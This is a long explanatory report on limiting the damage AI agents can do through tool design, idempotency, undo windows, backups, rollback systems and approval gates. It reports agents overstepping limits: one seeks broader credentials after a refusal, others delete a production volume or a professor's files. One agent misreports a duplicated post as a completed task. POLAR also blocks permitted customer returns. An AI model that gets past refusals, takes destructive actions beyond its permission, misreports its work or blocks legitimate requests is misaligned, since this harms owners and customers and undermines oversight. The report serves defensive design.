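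Agents that are refused access sometimes look for a way around the refusal, as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's tests, so narrowing one credential does little good if the agent can reach a broader one. Adam and colleagues add that a refusal late in a task can leave earlier changes in place and the rest undone. Saltzer and Schroeder had recognized a similar difficulty with withdrawing people's access to a file while they are using it.

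Permissions limited to what a task requires still allow harmful combinations of actions. In the Brown University scenario with the secret key, the user asked the agent to copy files and publish the project, so the agent needed permission for both. The harm came from copying the file with the key and then publishing the project.

Other mistakes need only one permitted action. Elevarus describes an agent that merges two groups of advertisements to help Meta's software learn faster, a change Meta's own system sometimes recommends. One group brings in leads (potential customers) for funeral insurance at $34 each, and the other brings in mortgage leads at $112 each. After the merger, the software aims both at a blended audience that suits neither. The agent is supposed to improve the campaigns and has permission to change them, so no check on its credential would stop the merger.

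## Tool design that limits what one call can do

An agent with permission to cancel bookings can cancel the right booking, the wrong one, or every booking in the database. The tool's designer determines how much one call can do by choosing which inputs the model fills in, which ones ordinary code sets, and what the server checks before acting.

### General and narrow tools

Suppose a car rental firm asks an agent to cancel one booking. With a general tool such as run_sql, which runs any SQL command on a database, the model writes the whole command. The correct command marks one row of the bookings table as cancelled. If the model selects by customer instead of by booking, it cancels all of that customer's bookings. If it leaves out the WHERE clause, which specifies the rows to change, it cancels every booking the firm has. All three commands are valid SQL, so the database will run any of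 them.

A narrow tool, cancel_booking, takes only a booking number. The firm's own code contains the SQL, so the model can't drop the WHERE clause or name another table. The model can still give the wrong number, but the tool can catch many of those errors if it also requires the pick-up date and refuses the call when the date doesn't match the booking.

| Mistake | run_sql | cancel_booking with a number | cancel_booking with a number and date |
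|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels every booking in one call | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Deletes the whole table | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Uses another customer's booking number | Possible | Possible | Refused unless the dates happen to match |
| Cancels a booking the customer wanted to keep | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Narrow tools also make rate limits more useful, because the agent has to cancel bookings one call at a time.

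Narrow tools make an agent less flexible, because someone has to foresee every action it will need. If a customer wants to collect a rental car from another branch and no tool can make that change, the agent has to give up or cancel and rebook, perhaps at a higher rate. A system with 40 kinds of record and four operations on each would need 160 tools, and the model would have to read their descriptions.

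A firm can keep much of the flexibility by giving the agent a general tool for reads and narrow tools for writes. The agent can run any read query to investigate a problem, but it can make only the changes the firm has planned for. The general tool needs its own read-only credential, since a database will accept a delete command from a tool called "search" if the credential allows it.

### Caps, required inputs and error messages

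Some jobs need one call to change many records, but the server can still cap how many. For a database, the tool starts a transaction, which is a group of changes that the database keeps or discards together. It runs the command, counts the affected rows, and discards the changes if the count is above the cap. Suppose the cap is 50 and an agent trying to remove 12 test records writes a condition that matches 5,000. The tool discards the changes, so no records are removed. A designer can also cap the number of recipients of an email or the amount of a refund.

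The cap on rows per call has to be in the server's settings. If max_rows is an input that the model fills in, an agent whose call fails at 50 can raise it to 5,000. Even with a fixed cap, the agent can split the work into 100 calls of 50, so the server also needs a daily limit on total rows.

A tool can also require the agent to name the environment it means to change, with no default. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the MCP specification, includes a sample database tool that requires a region with every query. The region determines where the query runs, so a wrong value sends the query to the wrong place. A safer design has the server compare the agent's answer with its own record of the target. The PocketOS agent's request contained a volume's identifier but didn't name an environment. If Railway's API had required one and the agent had written "staging", the server could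 have refused to delete a production volume. For a volume that both environments shared, the server would have needed a rule treating it as production.

When a call fails, the error message affects what the model does next. The Model Context Protocol specification distinguishes protocol errors, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, from tool execution errors, which the agent's software should pass to the model. In its example, a travel tool rejects a departure date because it isn't in the future, and the error message includes that reason and today's date. An accepted proposal for the protocol treats invalid inputs as tool execution errors so that models can correct them without a person's help.

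Messages about refused access need more care. "403 Forbidden" includes no next step, and the PocketOS agent responded to a failed login by finding another token. Zhu and colleagues give each refusal a fixed code with a recommended response. After a policy refusal, for example, the agent should tell the operator and not retry blindly. A badly written message, such as "Folder not empty, set force to true to delete anyway", can give a persistent agent the input it needs to get past the refusal.

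### How a lost reply leads to a second payment

Retries are harmless for reads but can repeat a write. An agent that pays invoices could pay one twice as follows:

1. The agent calls a payment tool to send a supplier $1,200.
2. The payment processor receives the request and sends the money.
3. The connection fails before the processor's reply arrives.
4. The tool reports a timeout to the agent.
5. The agent calls the tool again with the same inputs.
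6. The processor receives a second valid request and sends another $1,200.

The agent would have seen the same timeout if the processor had never received the request or had still been working on it. As Stripe's *Advanced error handling* points out, restoring the connection doesn't reveal whether the original request succeeded. If the agent never retries, some suppliers will go unpaid, and if it always retries, some will get paid twice.

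An idempotency key lets the caller retry a payment without risking a second one. The caller attaches a unique label to the request, and the processor stores the outcome under that label. If another request arrives with the same label, the processor returns the stored outcome and sends no money. At step 6, the agent would have received the receipt for the first payment. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* recommends this design because the caller can then respond to any failure by retrying until it gets a definite answer.

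Zhu and colleagues express the rule as a mapping from an application a and a key k to one execution:

E(a, k) → execution

Once E(a, k) exists, the server must not carry out another request with the same pair.

The protection fails if the agent creates a new key for the retry, because the server can't distinguish the retry from a deliberate second payment. Stripe may also remove keys once they are 24 hours old, after which it treats a request with the same key as new. An agent that resumes a stalled job two days later could therefore pay again despite using the original key. Stripe tells callers to stop retrying after 24 hours and find out what happened to the first request.

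Stripe also returns an error if a request reuses a key with different inputs. An agent might trigger this by rewording the payment's description when it retries. The obvious next step is to try a new key, but that is safe only once the agent knows that the first payment failed.

Under MCP, the tool's designer still has to prevent a retried call from repeating its action. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July revision requires a client that loses the connection while waiting for a result to send the call again with a new request ID. The request ID therefore can't serve as an idempotency key, and the tool needs a separate input for one. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that the protocol doesn't enforce idempotency and that developers often implement it badly or overlook it.

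### How well models handle retries

Small changes in a tool's wording can affect whether a model uses the key correctly. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on four simulated software tasks in which a tool call timed out. The researchers replayed each of the model's decisions in every situation it couldn't rule out, such as the original call having worked or failed. A retry that looks sensible if the call failed can create a duplicate if it worked.

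In one experiment, the model had a valid key from the first attempt and could also see an extra one. The rules for using keys stayed the same, and only the description of the extra key changed.

| Description of the extra key | GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key | With three more phrasings of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 decisions | 27 of 120 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 decisions | 113 of 120 |

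The larger models, Sol and Terra, reused the valid key in all 40 decisions. A business that tests the tool with a large model, then runs routine jobs on a small one to save money, could therefore have a problem that never appeared in testing.

In another experiment, the tool's documentation didn't fully specify what the agent could conclude from looking up the earlier request. Terra and the older GPT-5.4 retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when retrying was listed first. Liu and colleagues don't say which behaviour is better, and the effect came mainly from two of the four tasks. Still, the order of the options shouldn't affect whether a supplier gets paid, and clearer documentation would reduce that effect.

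It is safer for ordinary code to create the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the action:

k = hash(agent, type of action, inputs, time period)

The model can't invent a new key, because the same action produces the same key within a given time period. But if the period is ten minutes and the agent retries after 30 seconds, the retry has a 5% chance of falling in the next period and getting a different key. The key also changes if the description is reworded or a replacement agent takes over the job. Two intentional payments of the same amount to the same supplier within one period would count as one. For invoices, a designer could avoid most of these problems by computing the key from the invoice number alone, provided the firm pays each invoice in full and the server keeps its keys long enough.

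Many APIs don't accept idempotency keys. The same paper's fallback is to retry only after checking that the action hasn't already succeeded, which leaves a short interval in which duplicates can still occur. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) records a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a software announcement on LinkedIn and the call timed out. The agent listed the latest posts before publishing again. The original request took effect after this check, so the announcement appeared twice, and the agent reported that it had completed the task.

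In a similar task on Mastodon, the same model attached its own idempotency key and retried without checking anything, and only one post appeared. GPT-6 Astra also ended up with a single LinkedIn post after a request took effect late, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini sent an email twice after a server error. These are individual traces from an experiment, so they show how duplicates arise but not how often.

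Designers can sometimes avoid the need for an idempotency key by having the tool set a value instead of adding to it. If an advertising agent calls a tool that raises the daily budget by $10 and two retries also get through, the budget rises by $30. A tool that sets the budget to $60 leaves it at $60 however many times the agent calls it, unless somebody else changes the budget between attempts.

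### Preview and commit

A tool can also split a write into two calls. The first returns a preview of the exact effect without changing anything. The second makes the change, but it must refer to the preview, and the server rejects it if the request or the data has changed since. The server must calculate the preview itself because a model's description of a staged change can be wrong. A Railway user reported such an error after losing a database volume.

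OpenPort, the specification by Zhu and colleagues, builds such a process around drafts. Deleting a financial transaction would work like this:

1. The agent sends the tool's name and inputs to a "preflight" address.
2. The server calculates what the deletion would affect and returns a summary with a hash, and possibly a short-lived identifier for the preview.
3. The agent requests the deletion and includes the hash or the identifier.
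4. The server saves the request as a draft and deletes nothing.
5. A person approves or rejects the draft through a separate system that the agent's credential can't use.
6. If the person approves, the server deletes the transaction and records the outcome.

The hash ties the request to the preview. For tool t and inputs x, it is

h = H(C(t, x, I(t, x)))

I(t, x) is the server's summary of the effect, C puts everything into a standard format, and H hashes the result. If the agent previews the deletion of transaction 1428 and then asks to delete 1482, the hashes differ and the server won't run the request automatically. A model may produce slightly different inputs like this when it writes the same request again. The identifier lets the server reuse the inputs it has stored, so the model doesn't have to rewrite them.

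The hash may not detect changes made to the data while a draft waits for approval. Suppose an agent finds two copies of a $200 transaction at 9 a.m. and drafts the deletion of one. At 11 a.m., a bookkeeper deletes the other copy and adds a note to the one that remains. A manager approves the draft at 2 p.m., and the server deletes the only record of the payment. The request had not changed, and the summary still described one $200 transaction.

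OpenPort has an optional protection called a state witness. When the server creates the preview, it computes a hash of the state of the relevant records, such as their version numbers. It recomputes the hash just before executing the draft and stops if the hash has changed. The agent then has to request a new preview and a new approval.

How well this works depends on which records the witness covers. The bookkeeper's note would have changed the transaction's version number, so the server would have refused the deletion. If the bookkeeper had instead deleted the other copy without adding a note, a witness covering only the remaining transaction would still have matched, and the server would have allowed the deletion. With a witness covering the entire ledger, the server would refuse the deletion in both cases, but every new sale would also invalidate every waiting draft.

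Operators can let an agent skip the draft for certain tools during a limited period. For high-risk tools, the agent must also supply a written justification, and the operator can require a preview and an idempotency key. If the request fails any of these conditions, the server saves a draft and returns the reason. Within the permitted period, however, the agent reviews its own preview. A preview showing "5,000 records" may stop an agent that expected to delete one, but is unlikely to stop an agent that wrongly believes all 5,000 are test data.

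Zhu and colleagues ran 20 unit tests on the first version of their software, including tests of draft approval. They also sent it 80 malformed requests, none of which caused a server error. They had not yet written tests for the state witness or for repeated idempotency keys. The tests didn't involve language models, so they don't measure whether agents make fewer harmful changes with this design.

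### MCP's labels for tools

A program that connects an agent to dozens of tools needs a way to identify which ones can do damage. MCP lets a server attach four labels to each tool, and a blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the labels and their defaults.

| Label | Meaning when true | Value if the server omits it | How a client might use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation |
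| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the call with the same inputs is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | It deals with outside people or systems | True | Treat what it returns with suspicion |

A client that follows the defaults should treat an unlabelled tool as capable of irreversible changes. However, many servers omit the labels, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

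Labels are more informative on narrow tools. A server has to label run_sql as destructive even though most of its calls may be harmless queries, and a user who sees a warning before every query will soon stop reading the warnings. If the server offers separate tools for searching and cancelling, only the cancelling tool needs a warning.

Tools can also be difficult to classify. Iyer and Babu had two people independently rate the risk of their 100 simulated tools. The raters disagreed on cases such as a tool for updating calendar events, which could move a legal deadline. Iyer and Babu used the higher rating each time. MCP's labels can only be true or false, so deleting a draft email and deleting a customer database would get the same warning.

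More seriously, the protocol doesn't enforce the labels, so a server can label a tool read-only and have it delete files. During the original discussion of the labels, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. The project compromised by calling every label a hint and requiring clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for C# developers, says clients should never base decisions about using tools on labels from untrusted servers.

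A false label is most dangerous when it makes a tool seem safer than it is. Wrongly labeling a tool destructive gives the user an unnecessary warning, but wrongly labeling one read-only may lead the client to skip the only confirmation before a deletion. A false idempotentHint could lead a client to retry a payment that has already gone through.

A tool's label can be wrong even if the server's operator is trustworthy, because the developer may have made a mistake or changed the tool after labelling it. The NSA notes that a server the user has approved can often gain new capabilities without further approval. The blog post advises developers to use the labels for convenience, and to use network controls or sandboxes to enforce any restriction that must hold.

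### When the agent can bypass the tool

Limits built into a tool protect very little if the agent can use the same credential to call the raw API. Suppose cancel_booking runs on a developer's laptop and reads its database password from a settings file. A coding agent with a terminal can open that file, connect to the database directly and delete the whole table. The cap, the required date and the preview don't prevent this because they are in the tool's code, which the agent's command never runs.

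To prevent this, the owner can run the tool on a separate server that holds the platform credential. The agent gets a different credential that works only on that server, and the database accepts connections from the server but not from the agent's machine. OpenPort assumes this arrangement, in which the agent can't reach the application's database.

A tool server that has more authority than the agents calling it can become a confused deputy, using that authority for an agent that lacks it. MCP's specification addresses part of this risk in its advice on handles, which are identifiers that a tool returns for later calls, such as a shopping basket number. It says that a handle is "a name, not a capability", and that the server should check the caller's authorization every time. Without that check, an agent that supplied the wrong basket number could change another customer's order. The NSA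 gives the example of GitHub's MCP server, whose tools could get read and write access to all of a user's repositories, public and private. With that access, an agent could copy private code into a public repository.

Some agents can't work entirely through narrow tools. A coding agent needs a terminal to run tests and install libraries, and its owner can't predict every command it will run. The owner can still keep production credentials off the machine the agent uses and block that machine from connecting to the production database.

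Platforms can limit calls more completely by putting the protection in the API, where it applies to every caller. A row cap in the API limits both MCP tool calls and curl commands, while a cap in the MCP tool limits only calls made through that tool. Railway did this when it extended its delay on volume deletions to the API.

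## Actions that can be undone

Even with a narrow tool and a cap on rows, an agent will sometimes cancel the wrong booking. How much harm the mistake does depends on whether anyone can reverse it. One call may restore a cancelled booking, and a refund makes up for most of a wrong purchase, but nobody can recall a customer list that an agent has emailed to a stranger.

### Restoration, compensation and irreversible effects

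Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

1. A version history or a copy made beforehand holds the complete earlier state.
2. Whoever made the change can write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose an advertising agent lowers a campaign's daily budget from $500 to $50 by mistake. If the platform keeps the old value and the agent restores it within a minute, probably nothing is lost. If the mistake lasts a day, the agent can still restore the budget, but it can't recover the sales that the missing ads would have brought in. PocketOS's data still existed during the two days the company was without it, but only Railway's engineers could restore it.

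Compensation is a further action that leads to an acceptable state, though not the original one. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives the examples of cancelling a ticket for a fee and sending a correction after a mistaken email. Waghmare and Sufi require the cost of compensation to be limited and known in advance, so a refund button alone isn't enough.

Some actions cannot be undone, including destroying the only copy of something and disclosing confidential information. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, having a backup of the list does not remove the stranger's copy.

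Zhai and colleagues argue that a better model can't make an action easier to undo once the agent has taken it. Their proof is short because the result follows almost directly from how they define the categories, but the point is sound. A better model may send fewer wrong emails, but only the platform or the tool's designer can make a sent email easier to recall.

One estimate of how often an agent takes actions that can't be exactly undone uses ρ, the share of the agent's tools that only read or are exactly reversible. It predicts at least (1 − ρ)n such actions in n steps. This lower bound is too strong, because ρ counts tools and the risk depends on how often the agent calls each one. For example, if an agent has four tools and only the one that sends email is irreversible, then ρ = 0.75 and the formula predicts at least five irreversible actions in 20 steps. But the agent might read 19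 times and send one email.

### Soft deletion and undo windows

A platform can make deletions reversible through soft deletion, which marks a record with the time of deletion and hides it from normal requests but keeps the data. A scheduled job erases marked records after a set period, such as Railway's 48 hours. Until then, removing the mark restores the record.

This undo window helps only if

undo window > detection time + response time

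The response time ends when somebody asks for the restoration, which may be well after the agent has stopped. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday and the staff notice at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed, and a 48-hour recovery window closed 15 hours earlier.

The right length therefore depends on what the agent deleted. Customers at a rental counter will reveal a missing live database within hours, but nobody may miss last year's invoices until the accountant asks for them. Suppose that somebody is equally likely to notice the loss in any hour, that noticing takes m hours on average, and that the response takes R hours. With a window of W hours, the chance of recovery is

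1 − e^(−(W − R)/m)

The table uses a response time of four hours.

| Average time to notice | Recovered with a 48-hour window | Recovered with a 30-day window |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 1 day | 84% | Almost 100% |
| 1 week | 23% | 99% |
| 30 days | 6% | 63% |

A longer recovery window uses more storage and delays the erasure of personal data that a customer has asked a firm to remove. Soft-deleted files still take up room, so an agent tasked with freeing disk space may find that its deletions freed no space and then empty the trash as well. The owner can prevent this by restricting permanent deletion and changes to the window's length to a credential the agent doesn't have.

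Soft deletion doesn't protect against overwriting. An agent that sets 3,000 product prices to zero hasn't deleted any records, so recovering the old prices requires a version history, which keeps the previous value each time a record is changed.

Platforms can delay actions that affect outsiders. If an email service holds each message for 30 seconds, a person who spots a typo has time to cancel it, but the delay gives little protection when an agent sends messages overnight with nobody watching. An hour's delay would be more useful and is tolerable for a newsletter, though not for a password reset.

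### Backups outside the agent's reach

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in some old lecture notes. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Baude was at lunch at the time, according to a post on X that Карпенко (2026) quotes in Russian translation in *Чикагский профессор рассказал, как его подставила нейросеть Claude*.

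*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude recovered all the deleted files from Dropbox's version history. File-syncing services normally copy deletions to their own servers, so syncing alone may not preserve a deleted file. The earlier versions survived because Dropbox stored them separately from the files on Baude's computer. The cause of the deletion is unclear because it is not public which version of Claude was involved or how it had access to the files.

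Cross also describes an unverified case from September in which a developer told Claude Code to change only a test copy of a project. A directory junction, a Windows folder that leads to another folder, connected the copy to the original. The agent deleted about 48,000 of the original files in 103 seconds, along with the local version history kept by Git. If the account is accurate, neither the test copy nor the version history protected the project, because the agent could reach the original files and their history through the copy.

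A backup can also fail without any agent. TV4, which broadcasts the reality series *The Challenge Sverige*, investigated the loss of the show's finished edit and found human error and no AI involvement. Programme director Mia Lindqvist said a backup had failed (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet had reported in October that an AI agent deleted the edit, but the claim came from unnamed sources (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*) and TV4 denied it, so there is no good reason to count this as an agent's mistake.

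The case is still useful for judging backups. The raw footage survived, so the editors can re-edit the series, but the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027. Aftonbladet put the loss at hundreds of days of work, according to Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026). A company that has never tested restoring from its backup may discover a backup failure only when it needs the data.

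A sound backup is one that an agent's credentials can't delete, that is kept longer than a mistake is likely to go unnoticed, and that somebody has successfully restored. PocketOS's volume backups didn't meet the first condition because Railway's old API route removed them from view along with the volume.

### Undoing a mistake without erasing later work

Restoring a backup can erase newer data. If an agent corrupts a product list at 10 a.m. and the owner restores the whole database at noon to its state at 9:59, two hours of orders disappear. Any bookings PocketOS took while running on its old copy were also missing from the volume that Railway recovered.

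Waghmare and Sufi tested three methods of removing an agent's edit from a text file, which a colleague had sometimes edited afterwards. A three-way merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file to work out who changed what. The results were the same in all four test files.

| What the colleague did | Restore the saved file | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Three-way merge |
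|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| Edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Changes nothing | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| Edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Changes nothing | Changes nothing |

When the second and third methods change nothing, a person has to sort out the edits, which is slower but loses no work.

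Similar problems occurred in Git. A commit is a saved version of the code, and a simple command undoes the latest one. When a contributor had added a commit after the agent's, the command removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. In a database test, dropping a table that the agent had created also deleted a row somebody had since added to it. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check that only compared the two states would have passed.

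For a single value, a conditional undo avoids overwriting later changes. In the advertising example, the tool would change the budget back to $500 only if it is still $50. If a manager has since set it to $300, the undo does nothing. Waghmare and Sufi found that such conditional updates preserved later changes in their database, although their tests didn't include two people writing at the same moment.

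### Rating tools by how well their effects reverse

Waghmare and Sufi propose that each tool carry a rating that an agent's software can check before calling the tool. They rated 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, with help from AI.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Act freely | 333 |
| R1 | Meets the conditions for exact restoration | Act, then notify the owner | 31 |
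| R2 | A further action compensates at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4 | Irreversible | Never act alone | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are classed as irreversible. The software can lower a rating for particular inputs, such as a preview that writes nothing, and it rates any tool it doesn't recognize as R4.

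The researchers then converted MCP's own labels into the same classes for the 481 tools where they could compare the labels with the ratings. The classes differed for 118 tools. These included all 13 R2 tools in the comparison, because MCP has no label for compensation. If the software asks for approval from R2 upwards, using the labels instead of the ratings would change whether 61 tools need approval. Of these, 20 would run without the approval required under the ratings, including ten that are rated irreversible but labelled read-only. The other 41 would need approval that is unnecessary under the ratings.

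The ratings are drafts, so it is hard to know which is right in these cases. Sufi, a coauthor, reviewed a sample and rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's proposals in batches. Only 75 of Sufi's ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were higher, meaning harder to reverse. This was hardly an independent check, but it suggests that the count of 115 irreversible tools may be too low.

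The study also provides little evidence that finer ratings reduce the number of actions people must approve. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to see where different rules would have required approval.

| Rule | Approvals in 1,209 harmless runs | Attack actions stopped, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every write | 1,895 | 18 |
| Ask from R2 upwards, and before sending data out after reading any | 1,904 | 29 |

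The rating-based rule triggered nine more requests for approval than the simple one. It also stopped all 29 attack actions, compared with 18 for the simple rule, but only because it treated opening a web page as a way to leak data. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reads, both rules stopped 18. The 29 cases included only successful attacks that the researchers could tie to a particular action. These results don't measure how well the ratings catch an agent's own mistakes.

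Owners can test the ratings. The draft rated Git's commit tool R1 on the assumption that the undo command restores everything. In testing, the command worked for ordinary commits but lost the record of a merge in progress, so the rating needs an extra condition. Waghmare and Sufi warn that ratings can go out of date when a tool changes, and say their experiments don't show that the ratings reduce harm in real use.

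### Sagas

A task often takes several calls, and reversing only the last one may leave a mess. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, trace one solution, the saga pattern, to a 1987 paper on databases by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. A saga pairs each step with an action that compensates for it. A trip might go like this:

1. The software books a flight and records how to cancel it.
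2. It books a hotel and records how to cancel that.
3. It tries to book a car, but none is available.
4. It cancels the hotel and then the flight.

The software cancels the completed steps in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. The customer may still have to pay a cancellation fee, and a cancellation can itself fail. Before they are cancelled, the bookings also affect what other people can reserve, so the hotel may already have refused its last room to another guest.

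A saga is a sequence of steps, each paired with an action that undoes it. It runs those undo actions when a step fails, but many of an agent's mistakes are made through calls that succeed. If an agent books a trip to the wrong city, every call returns a confirmation, so nothing triggers the cancellations until somebody notices the mistake.

When that happens partway through a task, the software also has to determine how far back to go. Zhai and colleagues' method returns to just before the earliest action that conflicts with what the user now wants and that the agent can't exactly reverse. If the user changes the hotel after the agent has booked the flight, the flight booking can stay. They developed the method for users who change their minds, and in 1,008 test runs it produced results about as good as starting again while discarding far fewer completed steps.

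### Holding changes back until the end

A saga lets each change take effect and compensates later. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, instead delay changes until the agent has finished the task. Their software works in three stages:

1. **Prepare.** The agent works on a shadow copy, a private version of the files in which it can see its own changes and nobody else can. Messages, API requests and other outward actions wait in an outbox.
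2. **Validate.** The software checks the whole set of changes and waiting messages against the owner's policy, including where the information in each message came from.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the check passes, the software applies the changes to the real files and sends what is in the outbox. Otherwise, it discards both.

In one example, a clean-up command deletes many files inside a folder where the agent has permission to work. A sandbox would allow this. Cordon collects the deletions first and, because there are more than the policy permits, discards them before any real file is deleted.

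Chen and colleagues tested 45 tasks that each led an agent to a harmful action. Without protection, the agent completed all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14 and detected another five afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45. However, the researchers built the tasks around five kinds of risk that Cordon's policy covers, such as sensitive writes and mass deletions, so the result shows that Cordon works when its policy anticipates the mistake. Cordon would probably allow an agent to delete a single wrong file.

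The evidence on rollback is stronger because it depends less on the policy. In 15 trials, three for each of five kinds of failed step, Cordon left no unwanted changes and the task could always resume. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences, largely because it ignores untracked files, and the task could not resume in any trial. When a reviewer approved every risky action, tasks took 23% longer on average than without Cordon, including the wait for approval.

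Cordon's guarantees cover only the actions that pass through it. It can copy a folder, but not a live cloud platform. Holding requests in an outbox also causes problems when the agent needs a reply to continue. For example, an agent can't put a flight's confirmation number on an expense form while the booking is still in the outbox. Once the outbox has released a message, Cordon can only record what it sent and leave the owner to compensate for the effects.

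### Saving the means to undo each call

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, start from the case that Cordon handles badly, in which an agent has to change a live system and see the result before it can continue. Their software lets the change take effect at once, but requires every tool to have three parts:

1. **Prepare** saves whatever the undo will need. Before deleting a database, it copies the structure and all the rows.
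2. **Exec** makes the change.
3. **Reverse** is a script that uses the saved information to put the old state back.

A deleted database can be restored only if it was copied first, because the command that deleted it doesn't contain the data. Copying a large database may take much longer than deleting it, and the copy needs storage space.

In a test on a cloud system, a second agent built a library of 25 tools as the work required. Twelve of them made changes, and each of those had a working script to reverse its changes. No such script exists for sending outside mail or making payments. CoAgent marks tools that do these things as unrecoverable and delays calls to them until the agents ahead of the caller in a fixed order have finished.

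Lyu and colleagues designed CoAgent to keep several agents from interfering with one another, not to correct one agent's mistakes. In one of their examples, an agent copies a faulty setting just before another agent repairs it. CoAgent tells the first agent about the repair. If two changes arrived in the wrong order, it reverses them and reapplies them in the right order. CoAgent deletes the information it saved for reversing changes when the agent finishes, which is too early for an owner who discovers a mistake the next morning. Keeping that information for 48 hours or 30 days would give the owner time to undo the mistake.

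Reversing a change on the platform may also leave the agent's memory out of date. If its notes record that it removed a set of duplicate customers, it may remove them again after the owner restores them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks and found much more research on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from errors in it.

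### Refusing actions that have no way back

Software can instead refuse any action it has no known way to undo. POLAR, built by Kang and colleagues, looks for a series of steps that would reverse a proposed call and scores each one. A person writes down in advance how each tool's effects can be reversed, with a confidence between 0 and 1.

| How the step reverses | Score |
|---|---|
| Exactly | w |
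| Exactly, under a stated condition | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| By compensation | w × (1 − loss) |
| Not at all, or it affects an outside party | 0 |

The whole series gets the score of its weakest step:

score = min(score of each step)

POLAR refuses the call if it finds no complete series or if the score is below 0.80. With a confidence of 0.95, compensation that loses 10% of the value scores 0.855 and passes, while compensation that loses 20% scores 0.76 and fails. Because the score is the minimum across all steps, one irreversible step blocks the whole action. For the same reason, ten steps that each carry a cancellation fee score the same as one such step, although the customer pays ten fees.

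Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The table shows the change in average reward, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the agent did its task. The two stronger models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B, generally did best without POLAR.

| Customer service for | Four weaker models | Two stronger models |
|---|---|---|
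| Airline | Rose for all four, by 0.11 to 0.18 | Fell for both, by 0.07 and 0.12 |
| Shop | Rose for one by 0.03, fell for three by 0.03 to 0.10 | Fell for both, by 0.21 and 0.24 |
| Telephone company | Rose for two by 0.04 and 0.05, fell for one by 0.05, hardly changed for one | Rose for one by 0.02, fell for one by 0.06 |

The reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations but fell in five of the six involving the two stronger models. In the shop, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges, which are hard to reverse but which many customers contact a shop to arrange. GPT-OSS-120B tried to process returns 150 times and was refused each time.

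Even the gains for the airline may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, one of the weaker models, Kang and colleagues removed every rule except the one for exact reversal. The airline had no tools for exact reversal, so POLAR refused nearly every change, yet the reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak agent may do better when software stops it from changing bookings. The reward also doesn't measure prevented harm, because nobody checked which of the blocked calls would have been mistakes.

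A customer who wants to return a pair of shoes has already accepted that the return is final, so confirming the request is more useful. Kang and colleagues built a version of POLAR that does this but withheld its results because their records of the test conflicted.

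## Checks before an action: human approval and automatic classifiers

Unlike POLAR, a person or a second model can consider whether anybody wants an action as well as whether it is reversible. This check, called a gate, runs after the model chooses a tool call and before the agent's software sends it, so it can stop a single irreversible request.

### Three answers and three kinds of gate

A gate can allow a call, refuse it, or hold it until a person approves or rejects it. If the gate refuses the call, the model receives the refusal in place of a result, usually with a reason, and can try something else. Nobody may be available to review calls when an agent works overnight, so its owner has to decide in advance whether a held call waits until morning or counts as refused.

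The gate can apply fixed rules, ask a person, or use a classifier, which here means a language model that judges whether a call is acceptable. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that people took an average of 142 seconds to approve or reject 18 actions, or about eight seconds each. The automatic approver described in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) typically took about three seconds per command and cost about two cents per task.

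| Gate | Speed | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Almost instant | Somebody has to write and update them | Missing a danger nobody foresaw, or blocking a call that is harmless in context |
| Person | Seconds if present, hours if not | Interrupts the person and holds up the agent | Approving out of habit, or misunderstanding the call |
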